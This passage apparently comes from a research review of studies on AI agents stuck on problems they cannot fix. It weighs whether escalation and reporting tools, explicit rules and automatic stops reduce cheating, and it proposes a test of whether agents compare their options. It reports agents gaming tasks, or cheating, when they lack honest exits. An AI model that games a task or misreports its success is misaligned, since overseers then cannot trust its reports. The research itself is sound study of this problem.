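The lack of a way out can't be the whole explanation either. ImpasseBench agents could already finish honestly without the escalation tool, and 51.1% of runs on lasting barriers ended that way. The tool also came with an instruction to use it for problems the agent couldn't fix, so Chen and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement came from the tool itself. Matter's reporting tool came with instructions too. The tool and its instructions had no effect by themselves, but they worked well alongside a rule that named the form of cheating. But Matter didn't test the direct instruction and the tool without the automatic stop. Zhang's agents could always stop or escalate, so their good behaviour doesn't show what they would have done without those options.

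The threshold formula may help explain these results, although none of the studies tested it. Suppose an agent values a finished repair at 100 points, a handover at 60 and further steps at zero. It should carry on only if its chance of success is above 0.6, whereas any chance would be enough if it placed no value on the handover. An escalation tool would then help by giving the agent a better fallback. It would not help an agent that places no value on a report, which could be why Matter's agents ignored the tool until they also had a clear rule.

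The agents may have followed the instruction to escalate without comparing their options. Researchers could test this by keeping the tool and its instructions the same and changing only what escalation achieves. For example, they could tell some agents that a human will fix the problem within a minute and others that it will take a week. If the agents are comparing their options, they should escalate more readily when told that help will come quickly.
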